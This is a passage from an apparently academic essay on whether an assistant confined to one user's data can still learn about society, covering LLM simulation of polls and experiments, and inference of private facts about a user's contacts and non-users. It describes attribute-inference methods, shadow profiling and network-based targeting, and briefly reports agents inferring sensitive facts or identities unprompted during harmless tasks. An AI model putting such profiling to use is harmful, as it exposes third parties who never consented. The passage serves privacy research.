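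The model gave politics too much weight. Its networks contained 66 percent fewer friendships across party lines than chance would produce, or 82 percent fewer when it wasn't shown existing friendships. The figure from a study of Twitter was 47 percent, and even that may overstate the real divide, because the study selected users who followed politicians. GPT-4o and the larger of two Llama models produced no cross-party friendships. When Chang and colleagues had the model explain its choices, politics came up in 87 percent of the explanations and religion, the next most frequent, in 43 percent. Politics remained dominant even after they randomly reassigned the traits so that party no longer correlated with ethnicity or gender. The model also appeared to understate how much people befriend others of the same race and religion.

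Adding details about the invented people didn't correct this when the model made up the details itself. It gave an interest in social justice to 62.5 percent of the Democrats and almost none of the Republicans. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause is online text, which contains a lot of polarised argument and many articles about polarisation, but less about friendships between people who never discuss politics.

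Later work has found the same bias in other settings. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) examined networks that grew one tie at a time and found very many ties within political camps and very few between them. Kilaru and colleagues changed the language of the instructions but kept the people the same. The political divide hardly changed, but the religious one shifted considerably, especially in Hindi. People's friendships don't depend on the language used to ask about them, so at least part of what the model has learned about religion and friendship reflects the text rather than the people. Twitter is also a poor measure of friendship in general, so *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) uses surveys instead.

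A planner who relied on such a model would correctly expect friendships to cluster by party but would badly underestimate how many cross party lines. The planner would also not know who any actual person's friends were.

### How groups respond

Knowledge of how people respond matters most for manipulation, and evidence that models have it has grown quickly. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer in each condition of 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or beating the accuracy of human forecasters. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, adds a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, where the correlations were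 lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. In the original collection, accuracy stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted by the end of the model's training.

In a commentary, Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Bickley also highlights a test of misuse, in which the researchers checked whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones by how harmful they would be, and exaggerating every effect by a similar factor wouldn't change that ranking.

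Newer models can forecast the size of experimental effects with small errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the plans that economists publicly register for their experiments and had them forecast each effect. The test included only papers whose results first became public after the model's training cut-off. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

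The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result in 75 to 83 percent of cases. The forecasts also no longer doubled the size of effects. A line fitted to forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would be perfect. The models in this study stated effects directly instead of acting out respondents, which may have helped, but they were also several generations newer than GPT-4. Vivalt's sample favours well-documented experiments, and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer. A user who gives an assistant a sketchy description of a campaign will probably get a less accurate forecast.

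A model that predicts people's answers well may still be poor at predicting what will change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used language models to simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors in predicting answers were only 7 percent larger than those of simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were twice as large, at about 9 percentage points against 4.4. Effects on behaviour were the hardest to predict. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the participants but 0.39 in one model's simulation, which overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. Li and Ji used three small models that are now out of date. Vivalt's results, which come from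 newer models and mostly randomised trials, suggest that the weakness has lessened, but no one has run the newest models on the same 62 countries.

Small-scale targeting requires knowing whom a message affects most. According to *The AI interviewer*, a 2026 paper that reviews this research, GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another. An assistant with the same pattern of accuracy would be better at choosing one message for everyone than at matching messages to subgroups.

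People also respond in groups, after talking to each other. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o simulating the participants. In the original experiments, people had decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader who made the final choice. One task tested whether people accept more risk when they hear about lives lost than when they hear about lives saved. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human effects in all three experiments with individuals and in five of six comparisons with groups. However, the original experiments had been in print since 2022, so their results may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

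Developers can also add this kind of knowledge on purpose. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies not used in its training, the strongest model's predictions were 36 percent better aligned with the distribution of human answers. An assistant trained this way could then be confined entirely to one user's data and still have this knowledge.

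### Stereotypes, thin coverage and old opinions

Some of this amounts to stereotypes. In a test with 200 of their participants, Park and colleagues compared a simulation that used demographic facts with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75 percent of the time, but with the actual person only 61 percent of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers raised its agreement with the person to 73 percent and lowered its agreement with the generic simulation to 64 percent.

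Stereotyping makes a model a poor substitute for listening to people, but it is less of an obstacle to influencing them. A stereotype usually exaggerates a real difference, and someone who knows that a model doubles differences can halve them. This correction would be crude, because the exaggeration varies between questions, but real surveys could refine it. If the exaggeration is so strong that the model predicts worse than the uniform guess, the model fails the test for that population and method. This happened with the post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues had act out respondents. The same model may pass when it states the percentages instead of acting out respondents.

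Even within the United States, models predict some groups better than others. On the Pew questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.119 for very liberal respondents and 0.174 for very conservative ones. The gap is wider on the scale where a uniform guess for each group scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 100. Claude scores about 65 for the very liberal and 26 for the very conservative. Gong and colleagues also found larger errors for conservatives, but no significant overall difference by race or gender, though they used only two categories for each. For responses to experiments, however, Bickley notes that predictions were slightly better for Republican and white samples.

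Evidence from outside the West is thinner and less favourable. GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78 percent of a collection of published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and studies in non-Western settings, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*, a 2025 paper. In Taiwan, the language models that Ku and colleagues tested placed only 23 percent of respondents correctly on the scale from independence to unification with China, compared with 56 percent for the conventional model. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the language models hedge on a sensitive topic. If so, the answers understate what the models have learned. Li and Ji found no consistent relation between countries' socioeconomic characteristics and the accuracy of their unrefined simulations, so national wealth is not a reliable guide to where models fail.

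Premise 1 is closest to true for people who have written little and have had little written about them. An assistant serving a user in such a community may start with hardly any useful assumptions about the neighbours, but it would still have useful assumptions about the national government, the nearest large city and most of the people it might meet online.

A pretrained model's information about public opinion also goes out of date. If support for a policy rises by one percentage point a year, a model with three-year-old information will be three points off, which is small compared with the errors in the table of Pew results. A result from Park and colleagues suggests that ordinary attitudes change slowly. Picking the most common answer from the 2022 General Social Survey predicted 56.3 percent of their participants' later answers, while picking the most common answer among the participants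 themselves predicted 59.3 percent, on a slightly larger set of questions. The old survey was therefore nearly as useful as a fresh one for this purpose. But it could not have anticipated a sudden change, and a model may likewise have no relevant information about a new party, a war or a scandal.

### Polls in the training data

The models may simply have memorised the polls. The Pew survey dates from 2019, and GPT-4o-mini's training continued for several months after the survey that Gong and colleagues used was published. They acknowledge that the training text may have included documents with its results. Memorisation is a real concern, because models in Vivalt's study reported recalling some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures.

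If a model repeats a published table from memory, its score on that table is no evidence that it could answer a question no pollster has asked, or predict the effect of a message no one has tried. An old poll would also be a fairer baseline than the uniform guess, which is very easy to beat for a model that has seen the results. The best evidence that models do more than repeat what they have memorised comes from experiments whose results appeared after training. In case the most accurate forecasts were contaminated anyway, Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that a model had forecast best. The models still forecast the remaining papers better than a guess of their average effect.

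Even if all the other successes were pure recall, Premise 1 would still be false, because a memorised poll is information about people that did not come from the user's data. Someone who has memorised the census tables can tell a campaign manager where the pensioners live, even with no skill in sociology.

The inequality behind the argument for confinement shows where the premise fails. As before, S stands for the facts about society, D for one user's data and K for everything the assistant ends up knowing about people. Let T be the text and other material used in training. K now depends on both T and D, and the bound becomes

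I(S;K) ≤ I(S;T) + I(S;D | T).

The last term is what the user's data adds for a system that already has the training material. Confinement can keep this term small, but it has no effect on I(S;T), which was fixed before the assistant had a user. I(S;T) includes both memorised polls and patterns the model inferred from millions of ordinary sentences. Only a change in training, such as filtering the text, could reduce it.

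A defender could make the narrower claim that the assistant learns details about private people only from the user's data, which is much more plausible. Training text does contain details about anyone with a public record, and *InterviewSim* (2026) uses archived public interviews to simulate real individuals, much as the Stanford group did with its own interviews. But training text is unlikely to reveal whether Maria in Mill Street has signed the petition, who asked her to, or whether the two are still on speaking terms. For facts like these, the assistant may depend entirely on the user's files.

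## Other people in one user's data

An inbox consists almost entirely of what other people wrote, which counts against premise 2 of the argument for confinement, that one user's data describes one person. Suppose Tom, who lives on Mill Street, has an assistant that can read only his own files. Tom could not have learned from any pretrained model whether his neighbour Maria signed the petition about the data centre, but his inbox may well contain the message in which she told him. Maria never agreed to let Tom's assistant read her messages. She is a non-user, someone who does not use the assistant but about whom it may hold or infer information.

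Researchers call it interdependent privacy when one person's choices about data expose somebody else. Earlier work covered friends' posts, shared photos and genetic data. Assistants raise the same problem, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect personal information in such situations.

### Five ordinary files

Tom's mailbox holds messages in Maria's own words, each with a date and time. Her signature may give her employer and phone number. Attachments such as a CV, the minutes of a residents' meeting or a hospital letter she wanted him to read can reveal much more. Mail also contains what people say about each other. If another neighbour writes that Maria has started drinking again, Tom's assistant has a serious claim about her that may be false, and that she did not make, has never seen and cannot correct.

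A calendar entry for lunch with Maria shows where she will be at one o'clock on Friday, and a list of invitees shows which colleagues attend the same meetings. A couple of words can be enough to reveal something private. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), a language model inferred a medical appointment and possibly a pregnancy from an entry that contained a person's name and the word "Ultrasound".

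An address book contains very little text but covers many people. Many users fill in the organisation field to remind themselves how they know someone, so Radway and colleagues kept that field in their analysis (their example is "John Smith, Tinder"). On one phone, the field contained a term common in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the model inferred that the phone's owner was probably a member. The term is at least as good evidence about the contacts, since the owner filed them under it.

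In a group chat, Tom sees how the members talk to each other as well as to him. He can see who jokes with whom, whose questions get no answer and who left after an argument about parking. People mention that they are at the airport or stuck at work, and some share a live location.

A photo library shows who was with whom, and the files often record the place and date. It also contains text, sometimes including screenshots of private conversations that the library's owner took no part in. Radway and colleagues gave models only ten photos from each phone, and some of those photos were still screenshots of text messages.

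Chen and colleagues note that a user's instructions for a delegated task can also describe a third person. If Tom asks his assistant to arrange a lift for Maria, he may have to explain why she can't drive.

### Ties among contacts

When Maria writes to Tom and copies Ahmed and Joan, the header shows that she has all their addresses and thinks the same matter concerns them. A message that connects k people creates k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so these four people form six pairs, three of which do not include Tom.

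Appearing on the same list is weak evidence that two people know each other. A school newsletter that displays 200 addresses yields 19,900 pairs, and most of those parents may be strangers. One simple correction gives each pair a weight of 1/(k − 1) for each message, where k is the number of addresses. The weight is 0.33 for Maria's message and 0.005 for the newsletter. An assistant that can read the text learns more about Joan and Ahmed from "Joan, can you take Ahmed's ladder back?" than from a dozen headers that list them both. Group threads are especially informative because their members answer one another, and a forwarded message may include an exchange that Tom was never part of.

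But a user's data shows little beyond the user's own contacts. Network researchers call a person, their contacts and the ties among those contacts an ego network. Suppose Tom has 150 contacts and each of them knows 150 people: Tom, 30 of his other contacts, and 119 people he does not know. His ego network then contains 150 × 30 / 2 = 2,250 ties among his contacts, and his files may hold traces of many of them. Another 150 × 119 = 17,850 ties connect his contacts to strangers, and these appear in his files only when somebody mentions a stranger or copies one in.

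Even within Tom's circle, the lack of a record in his data proves little. Ahmed and Joan may talk on the phone every day, or message each other in a thread that doesn't include him. Contacts also choose what to let Tom see. His assistant learns about Maria from what she writes to him, and her sister or her bank may have rather different information about her.

### From a contact's messages to a profile

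An assistant can infer more about Maria than anyone has written down. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe two steps in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* The model first extracts the facts stated in the messages, then derives further attributes from them using general knowledge about the world and how common different traits are. In their example, Alice has ChatGPT help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. She has not explained her role at work, her relationship with the manager or what is wrong with her, but a model can use general knowledge of workplaces to make a plausible guess at all three. To study this, they built software that records each extracted fact with a link to its source message, looks up related facts from earlier conversations, and proposes conclusions with a level of confidence.

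The same procedure works on a contact. Suppose Maria tells Tom that she is "on lates" until the end of the month, and a week later complains that the handover ran over. The first phrase is British slang for working late shifts, and the second suggests a job in which one shift briefs the next. A model can combine such cues with its knowledge of who tends to use them:

P(group | cues) ∝ P(group) × P(first cue | group) × P(second cue | group).

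The table applies this rule to Maria's occupation, with invented figures.

| Occupation | Share of local workers | Chance of writing "on lates" | Chance of mentioning a handover | Estimate after the first cue | Estimate after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 5% | 30% | 20% | 38% | 70% |
| Factory work | 5% | 20% | 10% | 26% | 23% |
| Shop work | 10% | 10% | 2% | 26% | 5% |
| Office and other work | 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

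Two remarks about a rota raise the probability that Maria is a nurse from 1 in 20 to more than 2 in 3. The calculation assumes that the cues are independent within each occupation, which they may not be. A language model doesn't write out a table like this, but it has learned a good deal in training about how people in different jobs write, and it can use that to rank its guesses. Tom's mail supplies only the two cues, and the rest of the table comes from pretraining. A system with no knowledge of groups would learn much less about Maria from the same messages, so the failure of premise 1 also weakens premise 2.

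Researchers usually ask the model directly for ranked guesses. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt adapted from earlier work by Staab and colleagues. The prompt has the model act as an expert investigator, reason step by step about the content and language of one Reddit user's comments, and list its top three guesses for an attribute. Staab and colleagues provided the first large demonstration in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), using comments from 520 Reddit profiles. Human readers of the profiles supplied the reference answers for attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess matched their answers about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95 percent of the time. These scores therefore measure agreement with the readers, not with the people who wrote the comments.

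Later studies have asked people to judge the inferences made about them. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences that a model drew from their chat histories. The users judged 77.2 percent of them accurate and were neutral about another 7 percent. The group was small, and the participants had picked about half of the inferences themselves because they stood out.

Models can now identify people as well as guess their attributes. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that agents built on language models can work out who someone is by combining public evidence with scattered cues that don't identify the person on their own. The agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks. Re-identifying people in anonymised data used to require specialist skills, custom algorithms and manual checking.

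Tom's assistant has an easier job in one respect, because Maria's name is on her messages. It may also have years of her messages, along with other people's remarks about her. The difficulty is keeping track of which facts belong to which person. One participant in the ChatGPT study had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another found that the system had attached a stranger's name to them. A model has many more chances to make this mistake in a mailbox, where a single thread contains several people's words.

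### What phones revealed about family and friends

Radway and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale with an app called PRIVA-SEE, which 465 American adults installed on their own phones. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos that seemed likely to be sensitive. Two open-weight Llama models analyzed each kind of data separately and drafted inferences about topics such as politics, relationships and health. A further step selected the five inferences that looked most sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated each one and then saw the model's reasoning.

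The app read no email or messages, and the researchers limited the analysis of each phone to three minutes. They also directed the models towards the phone's owner. Even so, many of the inferences extended to other people.

| Subject of the inference | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| The user | 70.3% |
| The user or someone close to them | 23.9% |
| Family or a relationship | 9.6% |
| A child | 2.2% |
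| Someone else | 0.8% |

The shares add up to 106.8 percent because an inference can have more than one subject, as when it describes a pregnant woman with a child at school. If every inference had at least one subject, between 29.7 and 36.5 percent of them went, or may have gone, beyond the user. The uncertainty is mostly in the second row, where the model used phrases like "you or someone close to you" because it could not determine whom a fact was about. Inferences explicitly about family, a relationship, a child or someone else made up 9.6 to 12.6 percent of the total. About 2.3 percent of inferences contained the names of users, friends or relatives.

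Participants rated 48.8 percent of the inferences as accurate, 16.7 percent as somewhat accurate, and 30.9 percent as inaccurate to some degree. Radway and colleagues compare this favourably with the 24.4 percent accuracy that an earlier study found for data brokers, but the brokers had a different task, assigning people to age and gender groups.

A third of the errors were about income, often because the model inferred that someone was prosperous from living in a prosperous area. The study had recruited unusually many people on low incomes, so this inference probably failed more often than it would in the general population. In another 11.9 percent of errors, the model inferred something correct but attributed it to the wrong person. One participant explained that the moderately high income it had inferred was their husband's. The model also inferred that another participant had spent time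 with a horse, but the picture was of the participant's daughter.

Such mistakes lower the app's score at profiling its user, but they support premise 2, since the phone did contain a true fact about a husband or a daughter. It is harder to know how reliable the inferences about relatives were in general, because only the phone's owner rated them. Some owners were uneasy on other people's behalf. One, whose phone had suggested a connection to recovery from substance abuse, did not want it to be obvious who in their life was in recovery.

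### Facts that no single message contains

Some facts about Maria may emerge only when the assistant looks at several files together. Kim and Lee examine this problem in *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "second-hand privacy harms". Tom lets his assistant read his messages, mail, calendar and documents, all of which contain traces of other people. As Chen and colleagues summarise the paper, an agent can combine such traces into sensitive inferences about people related to the user. Maria might write that she will miss choir on alternate Tuesdays, Tom's calendar might show him driving her to the hospital on those days, and a neighbour might ask him whether she would like to borrow some headscarves. The assistant could infer from these that Maria has cancer, though none of them mentions it. Kim and Lee are among those who propose restricting an assistant's access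 based on what items could reveal in combination, as well as how sensitive each one is.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes agents that search several sources on their own initiative and combine harmless observations to infer sensitive information that nobody disclosed. It attributes this to an objective that rewards helpfulness more than it penalises intrusion.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, measured how often assistants state conclusions of this kind. Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented histories, each with a secret spread over several sessions. For example, a user has the assistant note the date of an appointment in one session, mentions the programme's code in another, and later comes across a public directory that lists the code as counselling at a named clinic. No single session connects the user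 with counselling. To check this, the researchers required all three of their validators to reject the conclusion after seeing any one session, and at least two to reach it after seeing the whole history.

The assistant then received an ordinary task that did not require the secret, such as writing a packing list. Yang and colleagues tested six systems for storing and retrieving memories, using the same small language model to write the answers. They counted a secret as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated it in full and linked it to the right person. This happened in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the memory system. The figure was 22.9 percent when the model received the whole history, and zero when it received none.

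These percentages understate what an assistant could deduce if asked. The model had instructions not to volunteer private facts, and the validators had already shown that each full history was enough to work out the secret.

In a further test, the researchers hid the names and identifiers shared between records by using a different label in each clause, but left the service, place and date visible. Among 207 comparable cases, disclosures fell from 15.0 to 1.9 percent with one memory system, and from 25.6 to 8.7 percent when the model saw the full history item by item. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between records. A real mailbox has many such links, because the same name appears on Maria's messages, in Tom's calendar and in the neighbours' remarks. However, most of the secrets in MemJoin are about the user, so its percentages may not hold for secrets about a contact.

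### How much of this is really inference

There is little direct evidence about people in Maria's position. Chen and colleagues classified how other people became involved in the risks reported by 58 studies. Of their 123 classifications, 100 concerned people who used the assistant themselves or dealt with it directly, 15 concerned bystanders, such as people picked up by a microphone, and only eight, from six studies, concerned people who appeared in a user's data. Most claims about what an assistant can learn about a contact, including several made here, therefore extrapolate from studies of users. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study and do not show how often each kind of involvement occurs.

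In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the idea that AI can infer "everything from everything". Some people conclude from this idea that the law may as well stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this conclusion privacy nihilism. They argue that many celebrated results rest on conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complex concept onto data that represents it badly or is unrelated to it.

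One of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's examples is a study that paid online workers to fill in a questionnaire about depression, then trained a classifier to predict their scores from the colours in their Instagram photos. Doctors use such questionnaires as only one part of a diagnosis, alongside interviews, examinations and medical history, so the classifier learned to predict a questionnaire score rather than to detect depression. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also doubt that an accuracy figure can settle whether a system works. One model predicts Americans' political party from their faces with 72 percent accuracy, but no one can justify a threshold for deciding whether that is accurate enough.

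Critics particularly object to what they call proxy hopping, where a model infers one thing, treats it as data and uses it to infer the next. One project used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred an emotion from the movement. Errors accumulate with each step. If a conclusion needs two steps to be right, each is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the conclusion is right only 49 percent of the time.

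PRIVA-SEE did something very similar. In one case the model used a user's location to identify the neighbourhood's voting history, and inferred from that history that the user probably supported the Democrats. It also treated the area's reputation for inclusivity as evidence that the user might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community. Other inferences were likely to be right because they were so general. For example, millions of Americans fit the description of a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, probably with dependents. Neither PRIVA-SEE nor the ChatGPT study checked how accurate guesses based on population averages would have been, so their accuracy figures do not show how much the models learned from the users' files.

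The criticism applies less to much of what a mailbox contains. A calendar entry for an ultrasound is obviously connected with a medical appointment, unlike the colours in a photograph, and Maria's statement that she signed the petition requires no inference at all. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inference undermines rules that protect information solely according to its type. They prefer contextual integrity, a theory in which it also matters who shares the information, with whom and for what purpose. Under that theory, Maria could legitimately complain if Tom's assistant used her message for something she would never have expected, even if nothing in it appears on a list of sensitive data.

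### Particulars about a circle

Premise 2 is false if taken literally, because Tom's files describe Tom and, less completely, everyone he deals with. A defender of confinement can still say that these are facts about a circle of people, not a population. The assistant may know that Maria signed the petition, works late shifts and is friends with Joan, but it cannot infer from this what share of the country opposes data centres. Even 150 such profiles would not be enough unless Tom's circle happened to resemble the country or the assistant could correct for the differences. In terms of the earlier bound, D can contain a great deal about Maria, Ahmed and Joan while I(S;D | T), the information D adds about society at large, stays small.

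For some purposes, knowing one user's social circle is enough. Tom's assistant could help the organiser of Saturday's protest by suggesting that Maria be the one to ask Joan, or it could tell an opponent whom to discourage first. Confining the assistant to Tom's data doesn't prevent either use. But it does prevent the assistant from learning the same things about the next town, where Tom knows nobody, as long as other people's assistants don't share what they learn.

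## Predicting people from their friends

Tom's mailbox contains many messages from Ahmed, but none about the data centre. Tom's assistant could still guess Ahmed's view of it from Tom's, because friends agree with each other more often than strangers do. Premise 3 of the argument for confinement is that one can learn little about others from a description of one person. If guesses like this one are clearly more accurate than guesses based on the town's average, the premise is false for the people around the user. The assistant could also guess the views of people who have never written to Tom, but its guesses would get less accurate with every step away from him.

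### Why friends are alike

Homophily is the tendency of connected people to resemble each other more than chance would produce. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Facebook Friends Closer* (2014), a study of students' online and offline ties, distinguishes it from homogeneity, in which everyone in a group is alike whether or not they are friends. If nearly all the students at a college are about 20, a student's friends there will be about 20 too, but knowing the student's own age doesn't help predict theirs. Musical taste was a better clue in that study. Unconnected students had almost no musical taste in common, so friendships depended heavily on shared taste.

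Homophily has several causes. People choose friends who are like them. They also meet most of their friends in streets, schools or workplaces where people are already similar. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, call these choice homophily and induced homophily. *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) adds that people adjust their behaviour, health and attitudes to match their friends', and that friendships between dissimilar people are more likely to end.

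An assistant can guess Ahmed's opinion from Tom's whatever made the two alike, but the cause affects how much Tom's opinion adds to what the assistant already knows. If they agree mainly because they live on the same street, it adds little once the assistant knows Ahmed's address. The cause matters even more to someone trying to manipulate them. Changing Tom's mind may also change Ahmed's if friends persuade each other, but if the two became friends because they already agreed, it may only end the friendship.

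People resemble their friends much more in some traits than in others. *Measure of Node Similarity in Multilayer Networks* (2016) compared people connected by phone calls, text messages and physical proximity, measured by Bluetooth. Connected people were no more alike than others in conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism. They were slightly alike in extraversion and tended to differ in openness. Similarity was generally stronger for social background, behaviour and attitudes, and it depended on the strength of the tie. An assistant that knows Tom is conscientious can therefore infer almost nothing about his friend Ahmed's character, but it can infer more about Ahmed's age, habits and politics from Tom's.

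### From a friend to a friend's friend

Suppose 10 percent of the town's residents are active in the campaign against the data centre, and the correlation between friends is 0.3. (A correlation of 0 would mean that friends are no more alike than strangers, and 1 would mean that they always match.) For a yes-or-no trait with share p and correlation r, the probability that two friends both have it is p² + rp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the probability that a friend has it when the first person does:

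P(friend has it | person has it) = p + r(1 − p).

If 10 percent of people have a trait and the correlation between friends is r = 0.3, a friend of someone with the trait has a 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 37 percent chance of having it too. If resemblance passes only from friend to friend, the correlation is r² = 0.09 at two steps and r³ = 0.027 at three, and the same formula gives about 18 percent and 12 percent.

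| Distance from the person | If the person is active | If the person is not active |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 37% | 7% |
| Friend's friend | 18% | 9% |
| One step further | 12% | 10% |
| Random resident | 10% | 10% |

If Tom is active, each of his friends is almost four times as likely to be active as a random resident, but most of them probably aren't. An assistant that had to answer yes or no for each friend would therefore answer no every time, just as it would without knowing about Tom, and would be no more accurate. Knowing about Tom helps only when the assistant ranks people or gives probabilities. For example, a campaign organiser who approaches ten friends of active members can expect to find about four sympathisers, compared with about one among ten random residents.

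Mutual information is a stricter measure. Averaged over active and inactive people, knowing whether one person is active removes about 10 percent of the uncertainty about whether a friend is active, and about 1 percent for a friend's friend. By this measure, premise 3 is a fair approximation for friends of friends but a rather poor one for friends.

The 10 percent and the correlation of 0.3 have to come from training, and any errors in them carry over into the estimate. Chang and colleagues found that language models greatly exaggerate how much friendships follow party lines. A model that assumed a correlation of 0.6 when the real one was 0.3 would estimate 64 percent for Tom's friends instead of 37 percent.

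The estimates beyond the first step also assume that Tom resembles Ahmed's friend only because both resemble Ahmed. Under this assumption, once the assistant knew whether Ahmed was active, learning about Tom would not change its estimate for Ahmed's friend. In a real town, the friend may live near Tom, work at the same place or know him directly, and any of these would make the two more alike than the assumption implies.

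### When friends resemble each other instead

The chain assumption can also fail when a person's friends resemble each other more than they resemble that person. Altenburger and Ugander call this pattern monophily, "love of one". It arises when some people strongly prefer friends of one kind, regardless of their own kind.

In a hypothetical population, half the people choose women for 80 percent of their friends and the other half choose men for 80 percent, regardless of their own gender. Someone's gender then gives no clue to a friend's gender, so the correlation between friends is zero, and the chain rule predicts zero correlation between friends of friends as well. But two friends of the same person have the same gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent, so someone's gender does help predict the gender of a friend's friend.

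Altenburger and Ugander found a milder version in Facebook networks from 97 American colleges, collected in 2005. They hid some students' gender and predicted it by a vote among either a student's friends or the friends of those friends. At Amherst College, whose network had almost equal numbers of women and men, 55 percent of women's friendships were with women and 51 percent of men's were with men. With so little homophily, friends were poor predictors. Across the colleges, friends of friends were much better. In simulated networks with monophily and no homophily, a vote among friends had no predictive power, while a vote among friends of friends worked well.

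This applies to a single mailbox, because Tom's contacts are friends of friends through him. If he coaches a girls' football team, his address book will be full of teenage girls and their parents, even if he resembles none of them. The assistant can use the contacts it knows about to work out what kind of circle Tom has, and then guess about the rest.

How much the assistant can learn this way depends on how extreme Tom's circle is. On Altenburger and Ugander's index of monophily, where zero means that people's preferences vary no more than chance would produce, Amherst scored 0.04 for both women and men. In their statistical model, this number is also the correlation between the genders of two friends of the same person, and it is far below the 0.36 in the invented population. A typical student's preference would then lie about 10 percentage points above or below the average, so an assistant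 with only one such circle could move its guess about an unknown contact from roughly 50 percent to 60. The researchers predicted much better than this because they combined the circles of all of a student's friends.

### Studies of people who had not joined

A shadow profile is a set of facts about a non-user, inferred from data that other people supplied. In 2013, a Facebook bug exposed email addresses and phone numbers that the company had gathered from other people's contact lists. It revealed private information about 6 million users, according to Garcia's *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*. Those people had accounts, but an uploaded contact list also includes people who don't, and several research groups have studied how much a platform could infer about them.

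Researchers usually test such predictions by treating some of a platform's members as non-members, so that they can check the results against known data. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, did this with the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities. They treated each university as a complete society, labelled some students as members and the rest as non-members, and let a fraction of the members share their address books. They then used the friendships between members and the links from those address books to non-members to predict which non-members knew each other, considering only pairs who had at least one member in common.

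The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used only the pattern of connections, such as how many members knew both people and how closely those members were connected to one another. The researchers trained it on four universities and tested it on the fifth. When at least half of the students were members and at least 40 percent of members shared their address books, it ranked a pair who knew each other above a pair who didn't more than 85 percent of the time at four of the universities. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

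Pairs who know each other are so rare that this score could hide many false alarms. In four of the five networks, there were only 2 to 300 such pairs for every 10,000 pairs who did not know each other. In *You are who knows you*, Horvát and colleagues therefore also report what share of the highest-ranked pairs did know each other. At three universities, it was at least 40 percent under most of their assumptions about who joins. The method did worst on Caltech, whose network was much smaller and denser than the others.

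*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested whether a social network could predict a personal trait, sexual orientation, for people who had not joined it. The researchers used 3.4 million profiles and 11 million friendships from the Internet Archive's public copy of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. Account numbers showed the order in which people had joined, so the researchers could pick an earlier moment and treat everyone who joined later as a non-user. They derived a simple classification of sexual orientation from the gender and romantic interests in people's profiles. They then trained a random forest on the existing users to learn how a person's orientation relates to those of their friends and friends' friends, and applied it to the non-users, about whom the platform would have known only whose contact lists they were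 in.

Predictions improved as the network grew, and a little more when a larger share of users revealed their contacts. With 60 percent of people inside the network and 90 percent of those sharing their contacts, the method chose the correct one of six categories for 52 percent of non-users who had at least one friend inside. Of the people who had stated a romantic interest, 47 percent were heterosexual men, so if the non-users were a similar mix, labeling all of them heterosexual men would have been almost as accurate.

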